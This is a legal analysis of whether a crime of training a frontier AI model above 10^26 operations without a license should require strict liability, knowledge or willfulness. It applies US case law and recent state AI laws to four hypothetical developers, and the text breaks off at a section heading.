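# Choosing strict liability, knowledge or willfulness for unlicensed frontier AI training

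## What the offense would be and how criminal law grades fault

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would require developers to get a government license before they train a very large model. If a legislature makes unlicensed training a crime, it has to decide what prosecutors must prove about the developer's state of mind. The mental state that a crime requires is called *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Common-law countries require it for most crimes, but they also recognize strict liability crimes, in which prosecutors don't have to prove any mental state for at least one part of the offense. Unlicensed training is hard to classify because a developer can exceed a limit on computation in open defiance of the law or through a spreadsheet error.

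### Training compute, thresholds and licenses

Computers train a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's numerical parameters until its outputs improve. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers write these large totals as powers of ten, so a hundred trillion trillion operations is 10^26. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days.

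In a licensing law, the threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer needs a license. Compute is only a rough stand-in for danger, but it appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a state department to review its compute-based definition every year. The department must consider how well a person can tell, before training starts, whether the definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

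A threshold may also change. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, and a threshold that once covered only frontier models starts to cover ordinary ones. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

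A license is advance permission from an authority that can refuse it. Registration is weaker because the developer only files information and then goes ahead. A law can require a license to train a model or only to release one, and the offense discussed here concerns training.

The same offense would matter under a treaty. Treaties do not ordinarily bind private companies directly, and private companies carry out most of the largest training runs. A treaty that limited AI training, as a published draft treaty on superintelligence would, would therefore depend on each member state passing laws that cover the firms on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids to states, and to enact penal legislation for that purpose. Civil fines would apply to companies too, but a company that expects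 a model to earn more than the fine can budget for it, and the person who ordered the run would not face prison under a civil fine.

### The model offense and its elements

The rest of this report uses an illustrative crime, the model offense: *a person commits a crime by training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without a license.* "Person" includes a company. The prosecution would have to prove three elements beyond reasonable doubt, and there are separate questions about what the defendant knew for each one.

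The first element is training. Somebody has to start the run and keep it going, which is hard to do unknowingly. The doubtful cases concern what counts as training. California's definition adds up the compute of the original run and of any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same method, as does the model offense. So a developer could take its own model, trained lawfully with 9×10^25 operations, add 2×10^25 of fine-tuning, and commit the crime during the fine-tuning.

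The second element is the amount of compute. A run is lawful until its total passes 10^26, and nothing visible changes at that moment. California's text partly addresses this by counting a company as a "frontier developer" once it has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the line. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention. The model offense requires an actual crossing, so a developer that planned to pass 10^26 but stopped short would be guilty of an attempt at most.

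The third element is the missing license. A company nearly always knows whether it holds one, though a clerk might forget to send a renewal. It may not know that it needs one, which is a different kind of ignorance.

The offense has no fourth element of harm, so the crime is complete when the total passes the threshold, even if the model turns out to be useless. This avoids a problem that dominates most writing on AI and criminal law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, points out that generative models behave unpredictably, so prosecutors may struggle to show that a developer knew of or intended the harm a model went on to cause. For this offense, prosecutors would not have to prove anything about the model's later behavior, and the fact most likely to be disputed is the size of the total.

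### The ladder of fault

American lawyers usually use the terms of the Model Penal Code to grade fault. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, completed the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and by 1983 more than 34 states had adopted some or most of it. Congress has never adopted it, and federal statutes still mix its terms with older ones. The Code ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy, and strict liability, which requires no mental state, ranks below them.

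| Level | What it means | Applied to the 10^26 element |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person acts with the conscious aim of doing the thing | The developer sets out to pass 10^26 |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that a fact exists, or practically certain of it | The developer is aware that the total exceeds 10^26, or practically certain that it will |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk | The developer sees a real chance of passing 10^26 and carries on regardless |
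| Negligence | The person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The developer never considers a chance that a careful developer would have seen |
| Strict liability | No mental state is necessary | The total exceeded 10^26 |

Proof of a higher level satisfies a lower one, so a statute that requires recklessness also covers people who acted knowingly. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from normal standards, so everyday carelessness is not a crime. It allows liability without fault, which it calls "absolute liability", only for "violations", petty infractions that carry no prison sentence. This report uses "absolute liability" more narrowly, to mean strict liability with no defense of reasonable mistake or due diligence (proof of having taken all reasonable care).

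Criminal law sets the required mental state separately for each element of an offense. A legislature could require that the defendant knew a training run was under way but require no mental state about its size, and the offense would still be a strict liability crime in the sense used here. A statement that the offense "requires knowledge" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which facts the defendant must know.

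The Code has no separate level of fault for willfulness and treats the word as satisfied by knowledge unless the statute shows that its drafters meant more. Federal courts have usually found that more was meant in regulatory crimes, and their reading is the one that matters for an offense like this one. Just Security explains that a person acts knowingly when aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, and willfully when also aware that the conduct is unlawful. The guide gives copyright and export control as examples of fields where the law may require willfulness in this sense.

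Prosecutors can also sometimes prove knowledge by showing willful blindness. A person is willfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so merely failing to check is not enough.

### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

A developer makes a mistake of fact if it thinks its training run used 9×10^25 operations when the run used 1.1×10^26. If the offense requires knowledge of the amount, the mistake is a complete defense because the developer lacked the required mental state. If the offense requires only negligence, the mistake is a defense only if a reasonable developer could have made it (or if it fell short of gross carelessness). Under absolute liability, the mistake is no defense.

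The other developer knew that its run had used 1.1×10^26 operations but did not know that the law required a license. That is a mistake of law, which traditionally is no excuse, with two relevant exceptions. First, an honest mistake of law defeats the charge if the statute makes awareness of illegality part of the crime, as a willfulness requirement does. The U.S. Supreme Court read the criminal tax statutes that way in *Cheek v. United States* (1991), largely because tax law is so complex. Second, a defendant who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong may have a defense.

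Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law can be hard to separate. Suppose a developer correctly counts 9.5×10^25 operations in its original run but leaves out the fine-tuning because it reads the statute as covering only the original run. Its belief that the total is under 10^26 is false, but the error comes from how it read the law. A prosecutor would call this a mistake of law, and the defense would call it a mistake about the amount. If the statute doesn't address the question, a court will have to decide. The Court of Appeal for Ontario faced the same problem in a tax case, *R v Klundert*, and held that a mistake about one's liability to pay could negate fault whether it was factual, legal or a combination of both. The court relied on the notorious complexity of the tax statute, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning would apply to a law with a single threshold.

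### Four test cases

Four imaginary developers serve as tests for each standard. Each trains a model without a license, using more than 10^26 operations, in a country that has enacted the model offense.

The *defiant developer* is a large AI company planning a training run of 3×10^26 operations. Its lawyers tell the chief executive in writing that the run needs a license. Review would take months and a rival is close behind, so the chief executive orders the run to start anyway, and it finishes at the planned size.

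The *unaware developer* is a trading firm that has never sold an AI product. It rents chips and trains a forecasting model with 2×10^26 operations. The engineers track the total accurately, and the whole team can see it on a dashboard. Nobody at the firm has heard of the licensing law or thought to ask a lawyer.

The *miscalculating developer* knows the law and means to stay under the threshold. It books 10,000 chips for ten million seconds (about 116 days), plans to use the whole booking, and expects each chip to sustain 8×10^14 operations a second, for a total of 8×10^25, comfortably below the threshold. A second engineer checks the multiplication but not the assumed speed. The chips actually sustain 1.1×10^15 operations a second, so the run reaches 1.1×10^26. Nobody keeps a running count, and the company finds the excess a week after the run ends, while writing the model's documentation.

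At the *unmeasuring developer*, the head of training also knows the law and thinks the next run will very likely pass 10^26. An engineer offers to switch on a counter, but the head of training refuses, forbids written estimates, and has the team delete the logs that could be used to reconstruct the total. The run ends at 1.5×10^26.

| Developer | Final total | Awareness of the amount | Awareness that a license was necessary |
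|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Unaware | 2×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Miscalculating | 1.1×10^26 | No; expected 8×10^25 | Knew the rule, believed it did not apply |
| Unmeasuring | 1.5×10^26 | Thought it very likely, avoided finding out | Knew the rule, avoided learning whether it applied |

The set includes the trading firm because it isolates ignorance of the law from other kinds of ignorance. The case may seem far-fetched, since a company that can pay for a run of that size can also pay for legal advice, but it could become more plausible as chips and methods get cheaper if the threshold stays the same.

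### Where the law stands in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have made unlicensed training a crime, and no court has tried such a case. Anyone arguing about which mental state the offense should require therefore has to compare it to older offenses and justify each comparison.

The closest existing rules are laws in three American states. California adopted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's act into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),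 from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes their common core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. The laws let companies design their own safeguards and give public bodies the means to check them, which is how Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's law.

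New York and Illinois go further, with a rule close to the model offense. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model above 10^26 operations in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement is a registration that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and it does not depend on any official finding that the model is safe. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty, and neither legislature wrote a mental state into that clause. The omission is noticeable because state of mind matters elsewhere in both acts, where the bans on misleading statements about risk exempt a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

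Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR comes closest to licensing, but it requires approval for a model's release, so a company could finish training first. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mention civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, which would go further than any of these bills. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported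 that, as of mid-September, there was no timetable for a vote on Sanders's proposal or on two other AI bills from senators.

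## The case for strict liability

If the model offense used strict liability, prosecutors would have to prove only the training, the total and the missing license. What people at the company believed about the total or the law would matter only at sentencing. American courts have accepted similar crimes since at least the 1860s, mostly in trades such as food and drugs, where one careless business can hurt many strangers. Lawyers call these crimes public welfare offenses, and the case for strict liability is largely that unlicensed frontier training belongs among them.

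### The public welfare cases

The main federal line of cases starts with *United States v. Balint* (1922). Prosecutors had charged several people with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the order form that a 1914 narcotics law required. The trial judge dismissed the indictment because it did not allege that the sellers knew what the substances were, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and had chosen to protect the buyers. It also mentioned that a seller has the opportunity to find out what he is selling and that prosecutors have difficulty proving what he knew. Both of these practical considerations matter for AI training.

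Francis Sayre, a Harvard law professor, supplied the theory in his 1933 article "Public Welfare Offenses". The offenses he collected used small penalties to keep whole trades up to standard, whereas ordinary criminal law condemns individual wrongdoers. The light penalties were part of the justification, because courts could tolerate an occasional unfair conviction when the defendant had little to lose. Sayre concluded that crimes carrying prison sentences ordinarily require proof of guilty intent. The majority quoted that line in *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that is the main obstacle to extending the tradition.

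Joseph Dotterweich was president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, although nobody claimed that he knew about the shipments. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). It held that the statute put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger", because that person at least had a chance to learn the facts, while consumers were helpless. The statute also gave immunity from prosecution to a shipper who had obtained a written guaranty from the supplier.

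Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap collector, had openly taken spent bomb casings that belonged to the government, thinking they were abandoned, and was convicted of stealing property worth $84. The Court threw out the conviction because theft has always required intent, and Congress had not removed that requirement merely by leaving it out of the text. The Court also explained why public welfare offenses are different. They punish neglect where the law requires care, the accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable effort, and a conviction brings a fairly small penalty and no grave damage to reputation.

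The closest match to a licensing crime is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Freed* (1971), about people accused of possessing unregistered hand grenades. The justices held that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, since nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing a grenade is not an innocent act. Everyone in the case agreed, however, that prosecutors had to prove the defendants knew the objects were grenades. A missing license corresponds to the missing registration, so *Freed* supports strict liability for that element of the model offense. It offers much less support for strict liability on the amount of compute, because passing 10^26 makes an otherwise lawful training run subject to regulation, just as being a grenade makes a metal object subject to it.

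### Executives who did not know

Strict liability can reach a company's officers as well as the company itself. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which grew out of *Dotterweich*, an officer is guilty if his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he failed to do so. This holds even if he did not take part in the violation or know about it.

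The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) shows how far strict liability can reach. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971 and, after some improvement, again in March 1972. Park testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury still convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and described a duty to look for violations and set up measures to prevent them. It also allowed one defense, that the officer was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If the defendant produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt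 that he had that power.

Park and Dotterweich paid fines, but in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld prison terms. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Health officials estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and investigators traced the outbreak to the company. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Their plea agreements stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them. The trial judge nevertheless sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

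Business groups asked the appeals court to strike the sentences down. In *U.S. Chamber urges Eighth Circuit to reject prison sentence for corporate officers* (2015), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the Supreme Court had approved fines in these cases but had never approved imprisonment on a strict liability basis. Two of the three judges upheld the sentences, but both relied on the defendants' carelessness. Tests of the barns had been coming back positive for salmonella since 2006, yet the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The DeCosters also knew how to eliminate salmonella, because they had done it on their farms in Maine. The lead opinion found them liable for negligently failing to prevent the outbreak, and the concurring judge wrote that *Park* itself requires negligence. The dissenting judge thought the two men had done almost nothing culpable. *DeCoster*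 is therefore good authority for jailing an executive who should have known, but it gives only weak support for jailing one who took every reasonable precaution.

For the model offense, the responsible corporate officer doctrine would reach the chief executive and probably whoever runs training, since either can order a running count of operations or stop a training run. It would not reach an engineer who follows the plan, though another theory of liability might. The doctrine developed under one food and drug statute, so a legislature that wants it to apply to unlicensed training would be wise to write it into the licensing law.

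### Why frontier training might qualify

The best argument for strict liability is that frontier developers are well placed to know whether they need a license. Very few organizations can assemble enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, and those that can employ people to plan compute. A company assembling that much hardware has every reason to ask what the law requires, whereas a corner shop could plausibly miss a rule about labels. *Balint* relied on the seller's opportunity to find out what he was selling. A developer has a better opportunity to know the size of its training run, because it chooses the number of chips and the length of the run.

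The possible harm is also larger than anything in the older cases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill from an advocacy group that focuses on extreme risks, includes findings that frontier AI carries a high risk of grave harm, that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and that the risk is created by a few actors who benefit commercially. The Institute uses these findings to support a civil claim rather than a crime, but if they are correct, they also support strict criminal liability. When a developer's own care is not enough, an outside review before training adds protection, and that protection is lost whether the developer skips the review by accident or on purpose.

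Strict liability would also remove the need to prove what a developer knew. The facts about a run are in the developer's logs, contracts and internal messages, and requiring proof of awareness gives the company a reason to keep those records sparse. *Staples* weakens this argument, because the Supreme Court answered the same complaint there by pointing out that juries can infer knowledge from circumstances. A booking for ten thousand chips is strong circumstantial evidence. Strict liability would help most with companies where many people had a part in the decisions.

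Finally, a developer that is unsure whether it needs a license can apply for one. The license would work somewhat like the written guaranty in *Dotterweich*, as a step the defendant can take to remove the danger of prosecution. The parallel is imperfect because an authority can refuse a license or take months to decide. But a developer that does not want to wait can plan a run far enough below the threshold that an ordinary mistake will not carry it over. The developer would give up some compute, and strict liability would impose that loss so that the public does not bear the risk.

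### Whether a training run is more like a grenade or a rifle

*Staples* is a hard case for this argument. Officers searching Harold Staples's home found an AR-15 rifle, which normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, which made the rifle capable of automatic fire. It was therefore a machine gun, which federal law required the owner to register. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and he received probation and a fine, though the statute allowed up to ten years in prison.

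The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. The government compared guns to the grenades in *Freed*, but the majority rejected the comparison because Americans have a long tradition of owning guns lawfully. About half of American homes had one at the time. Something can be dangerous and still be so common that owning it does not alert anyone to strict regulation. The majority also gave an example uncomfortably close to a compute threshold, a hypothetical law making it a crime to drive a car without a working emission control system. The justices doubted that Congress would intend prison for a driver who did not know his emissions had crept over the limit between inspections.

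Justice Ginsburg's concurrence separated three things the law might require a defendant to know. Translated to the model offense, they are:

- that it was training a model
- that it was training on a scale large enough to suggest strict regulation
- that the total had passed, or would pass, 10^26

The public welfare cases mostly fall at the middle level. The majority in *Staples* called "strict liability" a misnomer for them, since a shipper who honestly mistook acid for distilled water would not be guilty of shipping acid without the right papers. A careful advocate of strict liability would therefore keep the middle requirement and drop only the last one, along with any need to prove that the defendant knew the license was missing. That version still counts as strict liability, but it would spare a company that reasonably believed it was running a small experiment while a contractor used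 its account for a huge one.

In most respects, a frontier run is closer to the grenade than to the rifle. Hardly anyone does one, nobody does one by accident, and a developer that books chips by the thousand knows it is doing something unusual. The threshold is closer to the rifle. A run of 1.1×10^26 operations looks the same to its developer as a run of 9×10^25, just as the converted rifle could look like an ordinary one. Compute is also a rough proxy for danger, so crossing the threshold is weak evidence that a run is dangerous.

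The first set of facts should probably count for more. The decision in *Staples* depended on gun owners having no reason to check what they owned, whereas a developer planning a run near 10^26 operations knows that the amount of compute matters and can calculate it. But if frontier runs become common and nobody raises the threshold, unlicensed training will look more like gun ownership and the argument will weaken.

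*Staples* also has a limited reach. The justices were interpreting a statute that did not specify a mental state, and they described their holding as narrow and said Congress could explicitly remove the requirement. A legislature drafting the model offense could do so in one sentence. *Staples* would then still be relevant to arguments about fairness, but it would not control the outcome.

### The penalty strict liability can bear

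The ten-year maximum sentence was another reason for the result in *Staples*. The early public welfare crimes mostly carried fines or short jail terms, and the Supreme Court thought severe punishment was inappropriate for a crime that requires no guilty mind. The Court did not hold that a felony can never be a public welfare offense, and it acknowledged that *Balint* was an awkward precedent because the narcotics law carried up to five years.

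Lower courts have come closer to setting a maximum prison term for strict liability crimes. The Eighth Circuit asks whether the penalty is relatively small, whether a conviction gravely damages the defendant's reputation, and whether Congress meant to allow the punishment. It treats a one-year maximum as small enough, and it has cited another federal appeals court's decision that a two-year maximum for a felony was not. The Model Penal Code is stricter and bars prison for liability without fault. On this evidence, an individual should face at most about a year in prison under a strict liability version of the model offense, and even that should require some evidence of carelessness. The cases give less guidance about fines on companies.

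The argument from catastrophe can undercut the case for strict liability. The graver the danger from unlicensed training, the more supporters will want long sentences and the more a conviction will disgrace the defendant. Both make the offense less like the public welfare offenses for which courts have traditionally accepted strict liability. But a low penalty may not deter developers. In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court quoted a congressional committee's complaint that some manufacturers treated existing penalties as a license fee for running an illegitimate business. A frontier developer could treat a modest fine the same way, so the risk of prison for executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine probably matters more than the size of the fine.

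### Convicting the blameless

Justice Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, objected that guilt is personal. A court should not put the stigma of a conviction on someone who did not take part in a wrong, did not know of it and had no bad intention. Shareholders may fairly hold such a person to account for poor management, but a criminal conviction condemns him on behalf of the whole community. If he did nothing to deserve that, the condemnation is false, whatever good the conviction does elsewhere.

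Defenders of strict liability usually argue that someone must bear the burden of honest mistakes, and that it is fairer to place it on people who chose a risky and profitable business than on a public that had no say. In *Park*, the Supreme Court emphasized that executives accept their positions voluntarily. It also repeated *Morissette*'s observation that a defendant can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care, which suggests that few convicted people will be blameless.

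That reply works for most defendants but, as "usually" implies, not all. A developer might plan for half the threshold, hire an outside auditor and stop the run when its meter reads 6×10^25, then learn that the meter was faulty and the run had crossed the threshold. No further care that society could reasonably expect would have prevented the violation. The majority in *Dotterweich* would have trusted prosecutors to leave such a company alone. That offers little protection to a firm in a politically contested industry, and a cautious developer can't rely on it when planning. Supporters of strict liability can meet most of this objection by allowing a due-diligence defense, but they then have to give up absolute liability.

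The White House raised a related objection in *Executive Order 14294* (2025), which made it federal policy to disfavor criminal enforcement of regulations, especially for strict liability offenses. The order told agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead and to focus prosecutions on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. The White House argued that nobody can read the more than 175,000 pages of federal regulations, and that large corporations can afford lawyers to guide them through the rules while ordinary people cannot.

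The order is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. It applies to federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, so it would not cover a crime that Congress defined completely in a statute, but it might cover an offense whose threshold came from an agency rule. It exempts laws and regulations on national security, and the government could well put frontier AI in that category. Where the order applies, it sends proposed strict liability rules to a central office for review but does not forbid them. It also directs agencies deciding whether to refer a case for prosecution to consider whether the defendant had specialized knowledge or held a license in the industry, and frontier developers plainly have the knowledge. The worry about unreadable rules has little force against a single, well-publicized threshold aimed at companies with legal departments, but it has more force for a firm outside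 the AI industry that did not realize the rule applied to it.

### Strict liability for harm is a different proposal

People who call for "strict liability for AI" often mean strict civil liability, which lets a victim recover money without proving fault. The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes this approach and creates no crime. It would make developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in training pay for catastrophic harm that their frontier models cause, such as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could sue, and a state attorney general could seek civil penalties, generally capped at $5 million per violation.

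Strict civil liability for harm would apply to different events than the model offense. Under the bill, a licensed developer that followed every rule would still owe damages if its model caused a catastrophe, while an unlicensed developer whose model harmed nobody would owe nothing, even though it would have committed the model offense as soon as its run passed the threshold. The moral objection is also weaker against civil liability, because an order to pay compensation decides who should bear a loss and doesn't necessarily imply that anyone behaved badly. A person can consistently support strict civil liability for harm and reject strict criminal liability for training without a license.

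Some writers want developers to face criminal liability without fault. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime, and proposes strict liability offenses for developers covering public harm and systemic risks. Those offenses address what AI systems do, whereas the model offense protects an authority's chance to examine a project before the system exists.

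### The four test cases

All four developers are guilty under strict liability, including the version that requires awareness of a very large training run.

The *unaware developer*, the trading firm, was mistaken only about the law, and ignorance of a licensing rule would rarely excuse it even under a less strict standard. The firm's best argument is that a private forecasting model doesn't seem dangerous to the public, so it had no reason to look for regulation. A court might accept that from a small business, but less readily from one that rented enough chips to reach 2×10^26 operations.

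Strict liability decides the outcome for the *miscalculating developer*. The company meant to obey the law, left itself a margin of 20 percent and was wrong about the speed of its chips. It is guilty, and so probably is the executive who could have ordered a running count but did not. The conviction is defensible because a count would have caught the error in time, but that justification depends on negligence. If the company had kept a careful count with a faulty meter, the verdict would be the same but much harder to defend.

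The clearest practical advantage of strict liability is that a developer gains nothing by refusing to measure its training compute. Deleting the logs could still help the developer, because even under strict liability prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the run passed 10^26 operations. Without the logs, they would have to reconstruct the figure from chip rentals, electricity use and testimony.

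The *defiant developer* would be guilty under any standard, but strict liability could limit the punishment. If the offense carries at most a year because it has to cover honest mistakes, a chief executive who read the lawyers' warning and started the run anyway faces the same maximum as one who trusted a wrong estimate of chip speed. A judge could give the first the full year and the second a fine, but a year may be far too little for deliberately starting a run that the authorities might have refused to allow.

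## The case for requiring knowledge, and knowledge of which facts

If prosecutors have to prove that a developer knew what it was doing, courts have much less reason to object to a long prison sentence. Requiring knowledge also separates developers who chose to do the forbidden thing from those who were unlucky or careless, so a legislature could punish the first group severely without exposing the second to the same penalty. The severe penalty could apply to a company that watches its training compute pass 10^26 operations and keeps training, but not to one that passes the threshold by mistake because its chips ran faster than expected.

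American courts likewise presume that Congress wants proof of a guilty state of mind for each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal, as the Supreme Court explained in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). The presumption is at least as strong when a statute contains the word "knowingly" as when it mentions no mental state.

A law can require knowledge of the facts without excusing ignorance of the law. The trading firm could be guilty even though nobody there had heard of the licensing law, and other companies would gain nothing by withholding information from their lawyers.

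The justices also reasoned in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors' prescriptions, that a strong mental-state requirement makes the law less likely to deter lawful conduct that is close to being illegal. That concern is weaker for AI training, because a patient whose doctor is afraid to prescribe may go without pain relief, while a developer afraid of crossing the threshold can train a somewhat smaller model or apply for a license.

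Opponents object that knowledge is hard to prove. The government made this argument in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), but the Supreme Court did not think it outweighed the text of the statute. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Court pointed to ordinary evidence that a jury could use to infer knowledge. The defendant, a restaurant owner, had bought food stamps for well below face value, and part of the deal took place in a back room. A large training run would usually leave stronger evidence.

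### What "knowingly" applies to

If a statute punishes anyone who "knowingly" trains a large model without a license, grammar alone does not settle which facts the defendant must know. The *Liparota* majority quoted a treatise on a similar problem, a law against "knowingly" selling a security without a permit. The seller might need to know only that he is making a sale, or he might also need to know that the thing is a security, or that he has no permit.

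By default, the Supreme Court now reads "knowingly" in a criminal statute as covering everything listed after it, because English speakers normally understand the word that way. The case involved Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, who gave his employer counterfeit identity cards whose numbers belonged to other people. A federal statute added two years in prison for anyone who, while committing certain other crimes, "knowingly" used "a means of identification of another person" without lawful authority. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule.

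A court would therefore probably apply the "knowingly" in "knowingly trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without a license" to the training, the number of operations and the missing license. But the arguments for requiring knowledge are stronger for some of these elements than for others.

### Knowing that a training run is under way

Any version of the offense should require the defendant to know that it is training a model, though that knowledge will rarely be in dispute. But a company that rents out chips may know that the chips are in use without knowing whether its customer is training a model or using a finished one. Convicting that company of training would be like a case the justices imagined in *Flores-Figueroa*, in which a thief takes a passenger's bag and is charged with knowingly possessing the drugs hidden inside.

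### Knowing that the run exceeds the threshold

The statute in *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994) punished anyone who "knowingly" distributed a sexually explicit video if making it had involved a minor. On the most natural grammatical reading, a distributor did not have to know that a performer was under 18. The Supreme Court required that knowledge anyway, by seven votes to two, because the performer's age was the "crucial element" separating lawful from unlawful conduct. The 10^26 line has the same role in the model offense.

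Two features of the case weaken the comparison. First, the Constitution protects most sexually explicit material made by adults, so the justices had a reason to shield honest distributors, and that reason has no obvious counterpart in AI training. Second, the Supreme Court noted that producers, unlike distributors, could be guilty under a neighboring provision without proof that they knew a performer's age. Producers meet the performers and can check their ages, so it makes sense for them to bear the risk of error, and Congress separately required them to record ages. A developer is more like a producer, because it chooses the chips and can count the operations. But a performer's age is settled before filming starts, while a developer can only forecast a run's total operations until the run is well advanced.

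Prosecutors might try to avoid proving that a defendant knew about the threshold by calling it jurisdictional. Many federal crimes have a jurisdictional element, such as an effect on interstate commerce, which serves only to bring the conduct within the federal government's constitutional power. Courts don't presume that a defendant must know about that element. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), which the *Liparota* majority discussed, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement, but not that he actually knew the matter fell within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

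The argument has some appeal because nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations, and the threshold mainly determines which developers the regulator deals with. In *Rehaif*, the Court explained that jurisdictional elements don't describe the evil Congress wants to prevent, and the threshold arguably doesn't either.

That argument fails because, without the threshold, the model offense would cover training any model at all, which many companies do lawfully. Yermian, by contrast, had still told a deliberate lie even if the jurisdictional element is set aside. A somewhat arbitrary number can still separate guilt from innocence, as the age of 18 did in *X-Citement Video*, where the Court expressly declined to treat age as a jurisdictional fact.

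Drug law gives prosecutors a better precedent. Federal drug sentences depend partly on weight, and in *United States v. Collazo* (2021) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors must prove the type and quantity of a drug but not that the defendant knew either. The same court had earlier heard the appeal of George Jefferson, whom officers arrested at the border with 4.65 kilograms of a substance containing methamphetamine. Jefferson claimed he thought it was marijuana and didn't know how much he had (Willamette Law Online, 2015), but the court held that the knowledge requirement did not apply to every element of the offense.

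But Jefferson's account still described a crime, because importing marijuana was also illegal. The Ninth Circuit (2021) relied on a similar distinction when another drug defendant invoked *Rehaif*, answering that the element in that case had separated criminal from innocent conduct. The threshold also separates the two, so the drug cases give little support for ignoring what a developer knew about it.

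They would matter more if the law had penalty tiers. For example, a legislature might set a longer sentence for runs above 10^27 operations. A developer that knew it had passed 10^26 would already be guilty, and a court following *Collazo* could impose the longer sentence without proof that the developer knew it had passed 10^27. Fisher and Robertson (2020), in a brief in *United States v. Collazo*, argued that mental-state requirements arose partly to keep punishment proportionate, and so should cover drug quantity as well. The court disagreed, but a legislature worried about disproportionate sentences could adopt their view.

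### Knowing that no license covers the run

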